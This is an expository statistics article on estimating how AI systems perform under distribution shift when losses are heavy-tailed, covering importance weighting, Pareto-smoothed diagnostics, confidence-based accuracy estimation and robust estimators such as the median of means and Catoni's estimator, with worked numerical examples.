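# Estimating how AI systems perform under distribution shift when outcomes are heavy-tailed

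## What shifted conditions and heavy tails do to a measured average

Developers usually test an AI system on a limited set of cases and report an average, such as the share of questions it answers correctly or the mean loss from its mistakes. That average is a good guide to how the system will perform when other people use it if their cases resemble the test cases and no handful of cases dominates the total. Often one of these conditions fails. Statisticians call a difference between the test cases and later ones distribution shift. They call outcomes heavy-tailed when extreme values are fairly likely, so that a few of them can account for much of the total gain or harm.

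*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. Where possible, it scored the finished work both on cases the agents had been able to try and on cases they had never seen. Scores on the unseen cases were 18 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the agents' own forecasts of those scores were 21 points too high. Distribution shift may not explain the whole drop. Some unseen cases may follow the same distribution as the visible ones, and an agent that tunes its work to the visible cases will lose points on unseen ones even without a shift. A design no better than the starting one and a design that fails completely both score 0, so an average of these scores cannot show whether the losses from failure are heavy-tailed.

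### Source, target and estimand

Let the source distribution P be the distribution of cases that the available data came from, and let the target distribution Q be the distribution of cases the system will meet in use. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. Let ℓ be the loss on a case, such as an error or a cost in money. The test gives information about the mean loss under P, written E_P[ℓ], but the user wants to know the mean loss under Q, E_Q[ℓ]. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that was trained in West Virginia to predict from census data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% of people in Maryland.

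The estimand is the quantity we want to know, here E_Q[ℓ]. An estimator is a rule for guessing it from data, and the simplest is the average of the test losses. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, took the term "estimand" from guidelines for clinical trials. They ask evaluators to specify the population of cases, data handling, measurement and aggregation before choosing an estimator. The same test score can be used to estimate more than one estimand. In *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by NIST, the US standards agency, "benchmark accuracy" means performance on the fixed questions of a benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" means performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Under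 distribution shift, the system faces a population of dissimilar questions, which neither estimand covers.

Ordinary precautions such as cross-validation do not help much with distribution shift. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data and predicts it from the rest. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) point out that this method assumes training and test data share one distribution. They add that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in an intensive care unit, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

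### What can shift

Under input shift, also called covariate shift, the distribution of a system's inputs x changes, but the probability of each outcome or correct label y given x stays the same. Coding agents face something close to this. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with the problem statements in two standard benchmarks. Of the real requests, 88% contained little more than a bare statement of the problem, compared with 7% in the benchmarks. They then shortened and reworded 381 benchmark tasks to match real requests, keeping the underlying task and reference solution. On average, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of the reworded tasks than of the originals. This may not be pure input shift, because a terse request leaves more than one reasonable fix open, which weakens the link between the request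 and the accepted answer. The loss can be larger when the training data come from a different population than the test data. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026), models trained on one population of user prompts lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models trained on the population used for the test.

Under label shift, by contrast, the frequency of each y changes, while the inputs that go with a given y stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more people have it. A classifier trained on the old rate will tend to call doubtful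 cases healthy, so the true rate may be above 5%. Treating this as input shift would be a mistake, because a cough, normally weak evidence of pneumonia, becomes stronger evidence in an epidemic.

The relation between input and outcome can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is usually called concept drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, list new medical guidelines among its causes. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors once labelled bacterial pneumonia but may label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. Old data are least useful under this kind of shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that such changes are common in tabular data,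 where unrecorded variables differ from place to place, and that the source data may give little insight into the target.

Real shifts mix these types, and Cai and colleagues split a fall in performance accordingly. Let R_P(x) be the expected loss at input x when outcomes behave as under P, let R_Q(x) be the same under Q, and let S be a distribution of inputs common to both. Then

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

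The decomposition uses S because losses can be compared only at inputs that occur under both distributions. In the employment example, a large first term would mean that Maryland has more people of the kinds the model predicted poorly in West Virginia. If the middle term dominates, similar people hold jobs at different rates in the two states. The last term grows when Maryland has many people of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia and the model predicts poorly for them.

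### Heavy tails and the tail index

All of this concerns means, and a mean may rest on very few cases. Write X for the loss on a random case and Pr for probability. A heavy tail, in the sense used here, is one that falls off roughly as a power of the loss:

Pr(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−a) for large x.

The power a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 1.5, doubling the threshold x divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2.8, however large x already is. For a normal distribution, by contrast, going from 2 to 4 standard deviations above the mean divides the chance by about 700, and going from 4 to 8 divides it by about 50 billion. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (Van Parys and Zwart, 2025) gives the exact definition, which replaces the constant c with a slowly varying function L(x), meaning that L(ux)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed u > 0.

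The index a determines which averages are finite. For a Pareto distribution, the simplest distribution with a power-law tail, the average of X^k is finite only if k is below a. *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) contrasts this with distributions whose tails fall off exponentially, such as the normal, for which every such average is finite. A non-negative loss with a power-law tail therefore has an infinite variance if a is below 2. If a is at most 1, its mean is also infinite, so a sample average has no finite value to converge to.

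Two other summaries describe the tail directly. The quantile at level p is the smallest value that at least a fraction p of outcomes do not exceed; the median is the quantile at 50%. Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated fraction of cases, and many authors call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. (Whether a decision should rest on the mean, a quantile or expected shortfall is a separate matter.)

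### A worked example

Suppose the loss X on each case follows a Pareto distribution with minimum m = 1/3 and tail index a = 1.5, so that Pr(X > x) = (m/x)^a for every x above m. The mean is m·a/(a − 1) = 1, so every loss can be read as a multiple of the mean. The median is m·2^(1/a), or about 0.53. The worst 1% of cases begin at m·0.01^(−1/a), or about 7.2. Their average, the expected shortfall, is a/(a − 1) = 3 times that threshold, or about 21.5.

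*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) derives a formula for how much of the mean comes from the worst cases. In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, the worst fraction q of cases contributes a share q^((a − 1)/a) of the mean. When a = 1.5, the worst 1% of cases contribute about 21.5% of the mean, and the worst 0.1% contribute 10%.

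The variance is infinite if losses have no upper limit. Real losses are limited, but this helps less than one might hope. If no loss can exceed one million, the variance is about 770, and about 97% of it comes from the parts of losses above 1,000. Losses that large occur about six times in a million cases, so a standard error computed from a test of ordinary size will almost never reflect them.

### Why the sample average usually falls short

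About 81% of the losses in the example are below the mean. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives 92% for the still heavier-tailed distribution behind the "80/20" rule. Averaging many cases reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. About nine in ten tests of 100 cases contain none of the worst 0.1% of losses, and the expected average of those tests is 0.90, compared with a true mean of 1. More than a third contain none of the worst 1%, and their expected average is 0.79.

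The sample average is still unbiased, because a few large overestimates offset many underestimates. Van Parys and Zwart restate the standard result that, for large n, the average of n losses exceeds the true mean by more than Δ with probability about n·Pr(X > Δn), which is roughly the chance that at least one of them exceeds Δn. In the example, a test of 10,000 cases gives an average above 2 about once in 520 tries, typically because one loss was above 10,000. In the other tests, the average looks stable and tends to be too low. As n grows, the chance that a Pareto sample average falls below the true mean approaches 1/a when a lies between 1 and 2, so it is two in three here. The typical error shrinks as n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) if the variance were finite, and cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases.

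Binette and Reiter found this pattern in real data. They drew 50,000 samples of 2,000 California census blocks each, fitted a linear regression and a decision tree to predict house values, and estimated each model's mean squared error by cross-validation. Over the whole state, the linear model's mean squared error was 4.02, against 0.553 for the tree. The cross-validation estimates were close to these values on average, at 4.00 and 0.553, but cross-validation still picked the linear model, the wrong one, in 66% of the samples. The linear model's estimate must therefore have been low in most samples and averaged above 10 in the rest, so a few blocks with enormous errors probably account for most of its mean.

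### Rare failures and larger deployments

A rare failure with a fixed loss can look like a heavy tail, but it is an easier problem. Suppose one case in 10,000 fails, with a loss of 2,000 each time. This adds 0.2 to the mean loss, about as much as the worst 1% of the Pareto losses, and a test of 1,000 cases misses it nine times in ten. But the variance is finite, and the only unknown is the probability of failure. A million cases would contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate that probability to within roughly 10%. Under a heavy tail, the size of the next failure is also unknown, and bigger tests keep turning up losses larger than any before.

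If a deployment differs from the test only in having more cases, Q equals P, so there is no shift and the expected loss per case stays at 1. The largest loss still grows with the number of cases. In the example, its median rises from about 43 among 1,000 cases to about 4,300 among a million. An operator who has seen only the test could easily mistake a loss of 4,300 for proof that conditions have changed.

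Taleb and Douady show the same illusion in measures of concentration. When the tail index is 1.1, the largest 1% of values make up 66% of the total, but the share measured in a sample averages 41% with 1,000 observations, 49% with 10,000 and 61% with 100 million. Anyone comparing a small early sample with a large later one would see the top 1%'s share rise even if the distribution had not changed.

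### A shift in the tail

A real change in conditions could lower the tail index from 1.5 to 1.2 while keeping the Pareto form and the median of 0.53. The minimum would then have to be about 0.30.

| | Source, a = 1.5 | Target, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Upper quartile | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 99% quantile | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 21.5 | 82.7 |
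| Share of the mean from the worst 1% | 21.5% | 46.4% |

The shift nearly doubles the mean but hardly moves the middle half of the cases, so someone who checks a deployment by looking at typical cases would find nothing wrong. Counting large losses doesn't help much in a small sample either. Among 200 cases, the expected number of losses above 7.2 rises from 2 to a little over 4, but about one in seven samples of that size from the source distribution would contain four or more by chance.

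Changing the index of a Pareto distribution changes the ordinary cases slightly. A stricter example leaves the distribution of losses unchanged below the source's 99% quantile and sets the index to 1.2 only above it. The mean still rises by about 22%, even though 99% of cases follow the old distribution.

Fresh data from the target distribution would help, but less than usual, because the heavier tail raises the true mean and also makes the sample average a worse estimate of it. With a tail index of 1.2, the average of a large sample falls below the true mean of 1.78 about five times in six, and cutting its typical error tenfold takes a million times as many cases.

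## Reweighting old data to represent new conditions

An evaluator often has thousands of labelled cases from the source distribution and none from the target, sometimes because outcomes arrive late. A lender, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Importance weighting uses the source cases to estimate performance on the target by counting some cases more heavily than others. If one kind of coding request makes up 10% of a test and 30% of later use, each such request in the test gets a weight of 3, and every other request gets a weight of about 0.78.

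### The weighted average and its two conditions

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probability densities of input x under P and Q, and let R(x) be the expected loss at x. The importance weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Then

E_Q[ℓ] = ∫ R(x) q(x) dx = ∫ R(x) w(x) p(x) dx = E_P[wℓ].

The estimator is therefore the average of w(x)·ℓ over the n source cases. Evaluators who know the weights only up to a constant factor divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2020) note that this self-normalised version has a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

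The derivation needs two conditions. First, p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x)R(x) is not zero, because no weight can make up for a kind of case that never occurs in the source. Second, outcomes must depend on inputs in the same way under P and Q, so that the same R(x) applies to both.

If the second condition fails, reweighting can be worse than no correction. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The F1 score balances missed cancellations against false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated two changes. In the first, more of the customers were inactive. Assuming that the score had not changed gave an average error of 0.12, and reweighting cut the error to 0.01. In the second, a database fault set the recorded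 activity of half the customers to zero. The inputs again showed less activity, but many of these customers were still listening and had no plans to leave. Reweighting gave extra weight to customers in the old data who really were inactive, and the error rose from 0.09 without correction to 0.16.

An evaluator who sees only the inputs cannot tell these two changes apart. Leest and colleagues therefore use records of the data pipeline, such as a flag for each failed database lookup. They reproduce the known fault in the old labelled data and compute weights only from variables that the fault did not affect.

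Few evaluators know p and q, so most also have to estimate the weights. A common method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives x a probability π(x) of coming from the target, then w(x) = π(x)/(1 − π(x)). The largest weights are the hardest to estimate accurately, because it takes a lot of data to tell a probability of 0.99, which gives a weight of 99, from one of 0.999, which gives a weight of 999.

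### Judging a new decision rule from an old rule's logs

Reweighting also works when the system changes and its surroundings stay the same. A company may want to know how a new rule for choosing recommendations would perform before any customer sees it, when all it has is logs from the old rule. Estimating the new rule's value from those logs is called off-policy evaluation. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) sets out the standard form. Each log entry holds a context X, an action A that the old rule π₀ drew at random, and a reward R. The value of a new rule π is then estimated by

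V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(A|X) / π₀(A|X)]·R.

The ratio in brackets is an importance weight for actions. The company can compute it exactly if the old system recorded the probability of each action it took. The condition on outcomes holds as long as the same action in the same context still earns the same reward on average. Coverage is more often the problem, because the logs contain no evidence about actions the old system never took.

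Long tasks make this much worse, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a new agent always takes one particular action at each step, and the old agent took that action 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, only about one old run in 194 matches the new agent throughout. That run gets a weight of 194, and all the others get zero. Over 100 steps, only about one run in 37,600 matches, so two agents that differ little at each step can be almost impossible to compare from logs.

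### Heavy-tailed weights: a worked example

Let the input x be the difficulty of a task. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 under P and with a lower rate r under Q, so that p(x) = e^(−x) and q(x) = r·e^(−rx). Then w(x) = r·e^((1−r)x), and under P

Pr(w > t) = (t/r)^(−1/(1−r)) for t ≥ r.

The weights have a power-law tail with index 1/(1 − r), even though neither input distribution is heavy-tailed. The variance of the weights is infinite when r is 0.5 or less, that is, when tasks in use are on average at least twice as difficult as test tasks.

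Now let r = 0.6 and let the loss be e^(x/3). The mean loss is 1.5 under P and 2.25 under Q.

| | Tail index | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, under P | 2.5 | finite |
| Loss, under P | 3 | finite |
| Weight × loss, under P | 1.36 | infinite |
| Loss, under Q | 1.8 | infinite |

The weight and the loss each have finite variance under P, but both are large for the same difficult tasks. Their product, 0.6·e^(11x/15), has a tail index of only 15/11, so its variance is infinite. An evaluator who inspected the weights and the losses separately would miss this.

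The table also shows that reweighted data are a poor replacement for fresh data here. Cutting the typical error tenfold takes about 180 times as many cases if they come from the target, and about 5,600 times as many if they are reweighted cases from the source. A sample of 1,000 source cases contains, on average, one task with a difficulty above 6.9, but tasks that difficult contribute 16% of the target mean. The weighted average is therefore usually too low, as is the plain average of heavy-tailed losses.

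Paananen and colleagues call w the common weight and wℓ the expectation-specific weight. They show that the expectation-specific weight can lead to biased estimates even without a shift. They fitted a normal distribution to 29 ordinary observations and estimated how well it predicted a 30th, which they moved step by step from 0 to 20. The estimates became more biased as the 30th observation became more extreme, even when the draws came from the correct target distribution. This happened because nearly all of the average came from a far tail that the draws hardly reached.

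### How many old cases are enough

Weights with a finite variance can still be useless if P and Q are far apart. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, measure the distance by the KL divergence, L = KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w], which is the average log-weight of a target case. They prove that with n = exp(L + t) source cases, for any t ≥ 0, the average error of the weighted mean is at most

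√(E_Q[ℓ²]) · (e^(−t/4) + 2·√(Pr_Q(log w > L + t/2))).

They also prove that when n is well below exp(L), even the weighted average of a loss that always equals 1 will probably fall short of 1. Both results require the log-weights of target cases to stay close to their average, L. If the log-weights typically differ from L by s, the required sample size is between exp(L − O(s)) and exp(L + O(s)), where O(s) means some fixed multiple of s. When s is small compared with L, the required sample size is roughly exp(L).

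The two agents above satisfy this condition. Every run of the new agent has the same weight, so s is zero. The value of exp(L) is 194 for 50 steps and about 37,600 for 100.

In the exponential example, L = log r + (1 − r)/r. At r = 0.4, L is about 0.58 and exp(L) is less than 2. This is not a usable sample size, because the log-weights have a standard deviation of 1.5 and do not stay close to 0.58. The KL divergences of independent inputs add, so if a task has 20 independent features and each one shifts in this way, L is 11.7 and exp(L) is roughly 117,000.

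Even then, the log-weights have a standard deviation of 6.7, so the condition holds only loosely and 117,000 cases may be far too few. The weight depends on the sum of the 20 features. About 64% of target cases have a sum above 45, but only about one in 117,000 source cases does. An evaluator would need more than a trillion source cases for their range to cover 95% of target cases.

The error bound also contains E_Q[ℓ²], the mean squared loss under Q. When r = 0.6 and the loss is e^(x/3), this mean is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee at any sample size, even though L is only about 0.16.

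### Why a small standard error proves little

Evaluators seldom know L, so they usually estimate the variance of the weighted average from the sample and stop collecting data once the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis object that the estimated variance depends on the same rare, heavily weighted cases as the average. If the sample lacks them, both will be too low.

In one example, a source case is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target coin lands heads 70% of the time. The loss is always 1, so the correct average loss is 1. A source case with 50 heads has a weight of about 0.00016. Over half of target cases have 70 or more heads, but only about one in 25,000 source cases does. Most samples of 1,000 source cases contain no case with more than 66 heads. In those samples, the weighted average loss is about 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.1.

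An evaluator with exact weights could notice this, because exact weights should average 1. Self-normalised weights always average 1, so they hide the problem.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that, for any small tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. This sample size depends only on the tolerance, and is the same for every P, Q and loss whose mean square under Q is at most 1. A sound check, however, should need a larger sample to pass when P and Q are further apart. The result matters more in principle than in practice, because for a tolerance of 0.1 their upper bound on the sample size is about 2 × 10^303.

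They suggest instead checking the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights, averaged over repeated samples. If this share is below, say, 0.01, the sample is probably large enough. They also give a counterexample. Suppose a test draws evenly from a million kinds of request, but one of those kinds makes up just over half of all requests in actual use. A test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss that kind. Every weight in the sample is then about 0.5 and the largest share is about 0.001, so the check passes even though the sample includes none of the requests that make up half of actual use.

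### Pareto smoothing and the k diagnostic

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) checks how heavy the tail of the observed weights is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ones, such as the top 300 of 10,000. The distribution's shape parameter k, when positive, is the reciprocal of the tail index, so the weights have a finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1. Pareto smoothing then replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. Like clipping the weights, this adds some bias but reduces the variance. Vehtari and colleagues tested it on exponential distributions whose mean was between 1.3 and 10 times as large in the target as in the source, and smoothing gave a smaller root-mean-square error than the raw weights in every case.

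They also derive a rough rule for the number of cases that a smoothed estimate needs, 10^(1/(1−k)).

| k | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.7 | about 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 billion |

This steep rise is one reason they advise against relying on an estimate when k is above 0.7. Another is that bias then outweighs random error, so the estimated standard error no longer reflects the real uncertainty. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, the limit is lower. It is 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), where n is the number of cases, which gives 0.5 for 100 cases.

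The diagnostic can also detect trouble when the variance is finite. Vehtari and colleagues reweighted 10,000 draws from a Student t distribution to represent a normal one. The weights were bounded, which guarantees a finite variance. As the number of dimensions grew, however, k rose above 0.7, and by 128 dimensions only a few draws had a weight noticeably above zero.

For a bounded loss, such as an error that counts as 0 or 1, the k of the weights is a reasonable guide. For an unbounded loss, Vehtari and colleagues and Paananen and colleagues compute a separate k for the product of weight and loss. This matters in the exponential example with r = 0.6, where the weights alone have k = 0.4 and pass easily, but the product has k = 0.73 and fails.

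The effective sample size is the number of unweighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones. The usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², also ignores the loss. For 10,000 source cases in this example, it gives at least about 5,600. Vehtari and colleagues offer a rougher formula based on k, n/10^(k/(1−k)), which gives about 2,200 for the weights but only 18 for weight times loss.

The estimate of k is uncertain. With 300 values, its standard error is about 0.1, so perhaps a third of samples from this example would give a k below 0.7 and pass. The estimate also depends entirely on cases in the sample, so it can miss a heavy tail, as in the example with a million kinds of request. Vehtari and colleagues accept that such examples can be constructed, but say they have not met this problem in their applications except in very small samples.

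### Dividing a performance drop between inputs and outcomes

With some labelled target cases, weights can also help to explain why performance fell. The decomposition by Cai and colleagues compares losses on a distribution S of inputs common to P and Q. S has a density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both p and q are high. Weights proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) make the source cases represent S. This ratio is the probability π(x) from a classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs. Since it cannot exceed 1, these weights have no heavy tail, unlike q(x)/p(x).

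In the employment example, Cai and colleagues deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people who looked alike in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. The decomposition attributed a substantial part of the drop to changed outcomes. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without training data from Maryland.

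They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still in school. Its accuracy on the general population was 66%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from inputs that were rare or absent in the training data, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, a larger share of the drop came from difficult inputs that the data did contain. Reweighting the data was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

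A method that reduces one part of the performance drop can enlarge another. Cai and colleagues examined a satellite image classifier trained to represent source and target images similarly. This training reduced the part of the drop due to changed inputs but increased the part due to changed outcomes, because images with similar representations now had different labels more often. The classifier did no better on the target than one trained in the ordinary way.

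Heavy tails make the decomposition harder to estimate. In the exponential example with r = 0.6, the mean loss is 1.50 under P, 1.64 under S and 2.25 under Q. The outcome term is zero, as it should be, and about four-fifths of the rise comes from the last term, which covers inputs that are rare in the source. Estimating that term requires the mean of labelled target losses, which have a tail index of 1.8. A small target sample will usually understate both the total rise and the share due to rare inputs.

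### Predicting accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on target cases from its own confidence, without any target labels. The simplest takes the average confidence as the estimate: if the classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 90%. Classifiers tend to be overconfident, so evaluators usually adjust the confidence on labelled source data first. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe three common adjustments:

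- Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that average confidence equals accuracy on the source data.
- Difference of confidences subtracts the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the source data.
- Average thresholded confidence finds a threshold such that the share of source cases above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target cases above the same threshold is then the estimate.

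All of these assume that a given level of confidence means the same under Q as under P. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that such estimates tend to be too high under distribution shift, because a detector can remain confident while choosing the wrong class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns against relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, because its predictions become biased under shift. The errors can be large. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a video model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On a new benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its old confidence threshold and 87% with one chosen on that benchmark.

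More unlabelled data cannot solve this. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this by constructing two target distributions with the same inputs but different labels. A rule that uses no target labels must behave the same way on both, so it cannot be right about both. Guarantees are possible if the evaluator can assume a particular kind of shift, such as pure input shift or pure label shift.

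*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies label shift when a language model judges whether answers are correct. The evaluator measures the judge's mistakes on a calibration set with known labels and uses them to correct the judge's verdicts on a test set. Most correction methods become biased if the share of correct answers differs between the two sets. A method that adjusts for the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect answers stays unbiased if those two rates are the same in both sets.

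For less drastic shifts, estimates based on a model's confidence can be fairly accurate. Li and colleagues compared methods on 197 shifts in image classification, including artificial corruptions and skin images from other institutions. Average thresholded confidence had a mean error of 4.4 percentage points, or 3.5 with a separate threshold for each predicted class. When the target data contained only the two classes that were rarest in training, the average error rose to 27.0 points for the standard methods and 21.7 for the versions that adjust each class separately.

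Li and colleagues estimated accuracy and other bounded scores, and their results do not apply to unbounded losses. If a method is wrong about only 0.1% of cases, its estimate of accuracy is off by at most 0.1 percentage points. But in a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.2, the worst 0.1% of cases contribute 32% of the mean loss. Confidence also estimates how likely an error is, not how large the loss will be. Average confidence could match accuracy under Q exactly even if each error caused a hundred times as much loss as before.

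An evaluator could train another model to predict the size of the loss, but that model would have to extrapolate to losses larger than any in the source data. In one test, Leest and colleagues estimated an error with no upper bound, for a model that predicts trip duration. However, that model predicts the logarithm of the duration, and taking logarithms turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. Their results therefore give little indication of how well the method would estimate a mean error in minutes if a few trips were extremely long.

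## Estimators that limit the effect of extreme observations

In a test of 1,000 cases, one loss of 5,000 adds 5 to the average. Robust estimators discard or shrink the most extreme values to limit how far a single case can move the result. When losses have a long upper tail, this usually makes the estimate fall below the true mean.

### Three robust averages

A trimmed mean discards the j smallest and j largest of n values and averages the rest. It equals the plain average when j = 0 and the median when j is as large as possible. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) show in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that a small j is often enough, even in a large sample.

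The median of means also needs only simple arithmetic. It splits the cases at random into b blocks of equal size, averages each block, and takes the median of the b averages. One extreme value can distort the average of its own block, but the median hardly depends on how large that average is.

Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that the plain average is the number y for which the deviations Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe a version that solves this equation instead:

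Catoni's estimator of the mean is the value y that solves Σ ψ(s(Xᵢ − y)) = 0, where the Xᵢ are the observed outcomes, s > 0 is a scale parameter, and ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for x < 0. Because ψ grows only logarithmically, an extreme observation has less effect on this estimate than on the sample mean.

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary values count almost in full. Far from zero, it grows only logarithmically, so a deviation of 100 counts as about 8.5 when s = 1. The constant s sets where the shrinking begins.

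### A worked example

Suppose a test gives nine losses, in this order: 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.5, 40, 0.7. The three consecutive blocks of three have averages of 0.5, 0.7 and 13.7, so the median of means is 0.7.

| Estimator | With a loss of 40 | If that loss were 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.98 | 445 |
| Trimmed mean, j = 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Median of means, b = 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
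| Catoni's estimator, s = 1 | 1.50 | 3.3 |

Which estimate is best depends on how often losses as large as 40 occur, and nine losses are too few to tell. If the losses follow the Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5 and mean 1, a loss of 40 or more happens about once in 1,300 cases, and 0.7 is much closer to the true mean than the plain average of 4.98. But if one case in nine produces a loss of 40, the true mean is about 5 and the plain average is right.

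### Guarantees with finite variance

Let σ be the standard deviation of the losses, n the number of losses sampled, and δ the acceptable chance that the error exceeds a stated bound. For normally distributed losses, the error of the plain average stays within σ√(2·log(2/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. If an evaluator knows only that the variance is finite, the best general bound for the plain average is close to σ/√(nδ), which is much larger when δ is small. Statisticians call an estimator sub-Gaussian if, for every distribution with finite variance, its error stays within a constant multiple of the bound for normal data.

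The median of means has this property because each block average lies within 2σ√(b/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4, and the median can be further off only if at least half of the block averages are. The chance of that is at most e^(−b/8), so an evaluator who wants a small δ uses more blocks.

The next table gives the bounds for δ = 0.001, in multiples of σ/√n.

| Estimator | Setting | Error bound |
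|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | 31.6 |
| Median of means | 56 blocks | about 15 |
| Catoni's estimator | s chosen using σ | 3.9 |
| Trimmed mean, any sample that is not too small | j = 9 | 52 |
| Trimmed mean, large enough samples | j = 9 | slightly above 4 |

The general bound for the trimmed mean is worse here than the bound for the plain average, unless δ is smaller, such as 0.0001. Oliveira and colleagues prove a much tighter bound for samples above a size that depends on the distribution.

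Catoni's estimator has the best possible constant, but it requires the variance or a good upper bound on it. *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) constructs an estimator that reaches the same constant in large samples without knowing either. The evaluator still has to choose δ first. Lugosi and Mendelson show that no single estimator can be sub-Gaussian over a wide range of δ for all distributions with finite variance.

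### The best rate when the variance is infinite

Now suppose that the variance is infinite but that M = E[|X − μ|^(1+ε)] is finite for some ε between 0 and 1, where μ is the true mean. With about 8·log(2/δ) blocks, the median of means has an error of at most

8·(12·M^(1/ε)·log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The error therefore shrinks as n^(−ε/(1+ε)). Lugosi and Mendelson also give a matching lower bound: for any estimator, some distribution with the same M produces errors of this order with probability at least δ. At ε = 1 the rate is the familiar n^(−1/2).

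For the Pareto distribution with index 1.5, ε can be any number below 0.5, so the guaranteed rate is slightly slower than n^(−1/3). The typical error of the plain average already shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), so the benefit of robust estimators is that they lower the chance of a very large error. If the evaluator lowers δ from 0.01 to 0.00001, the error bound for the plain average grows about a hundredfold, while the bound for the median of means grows by less than 40%.

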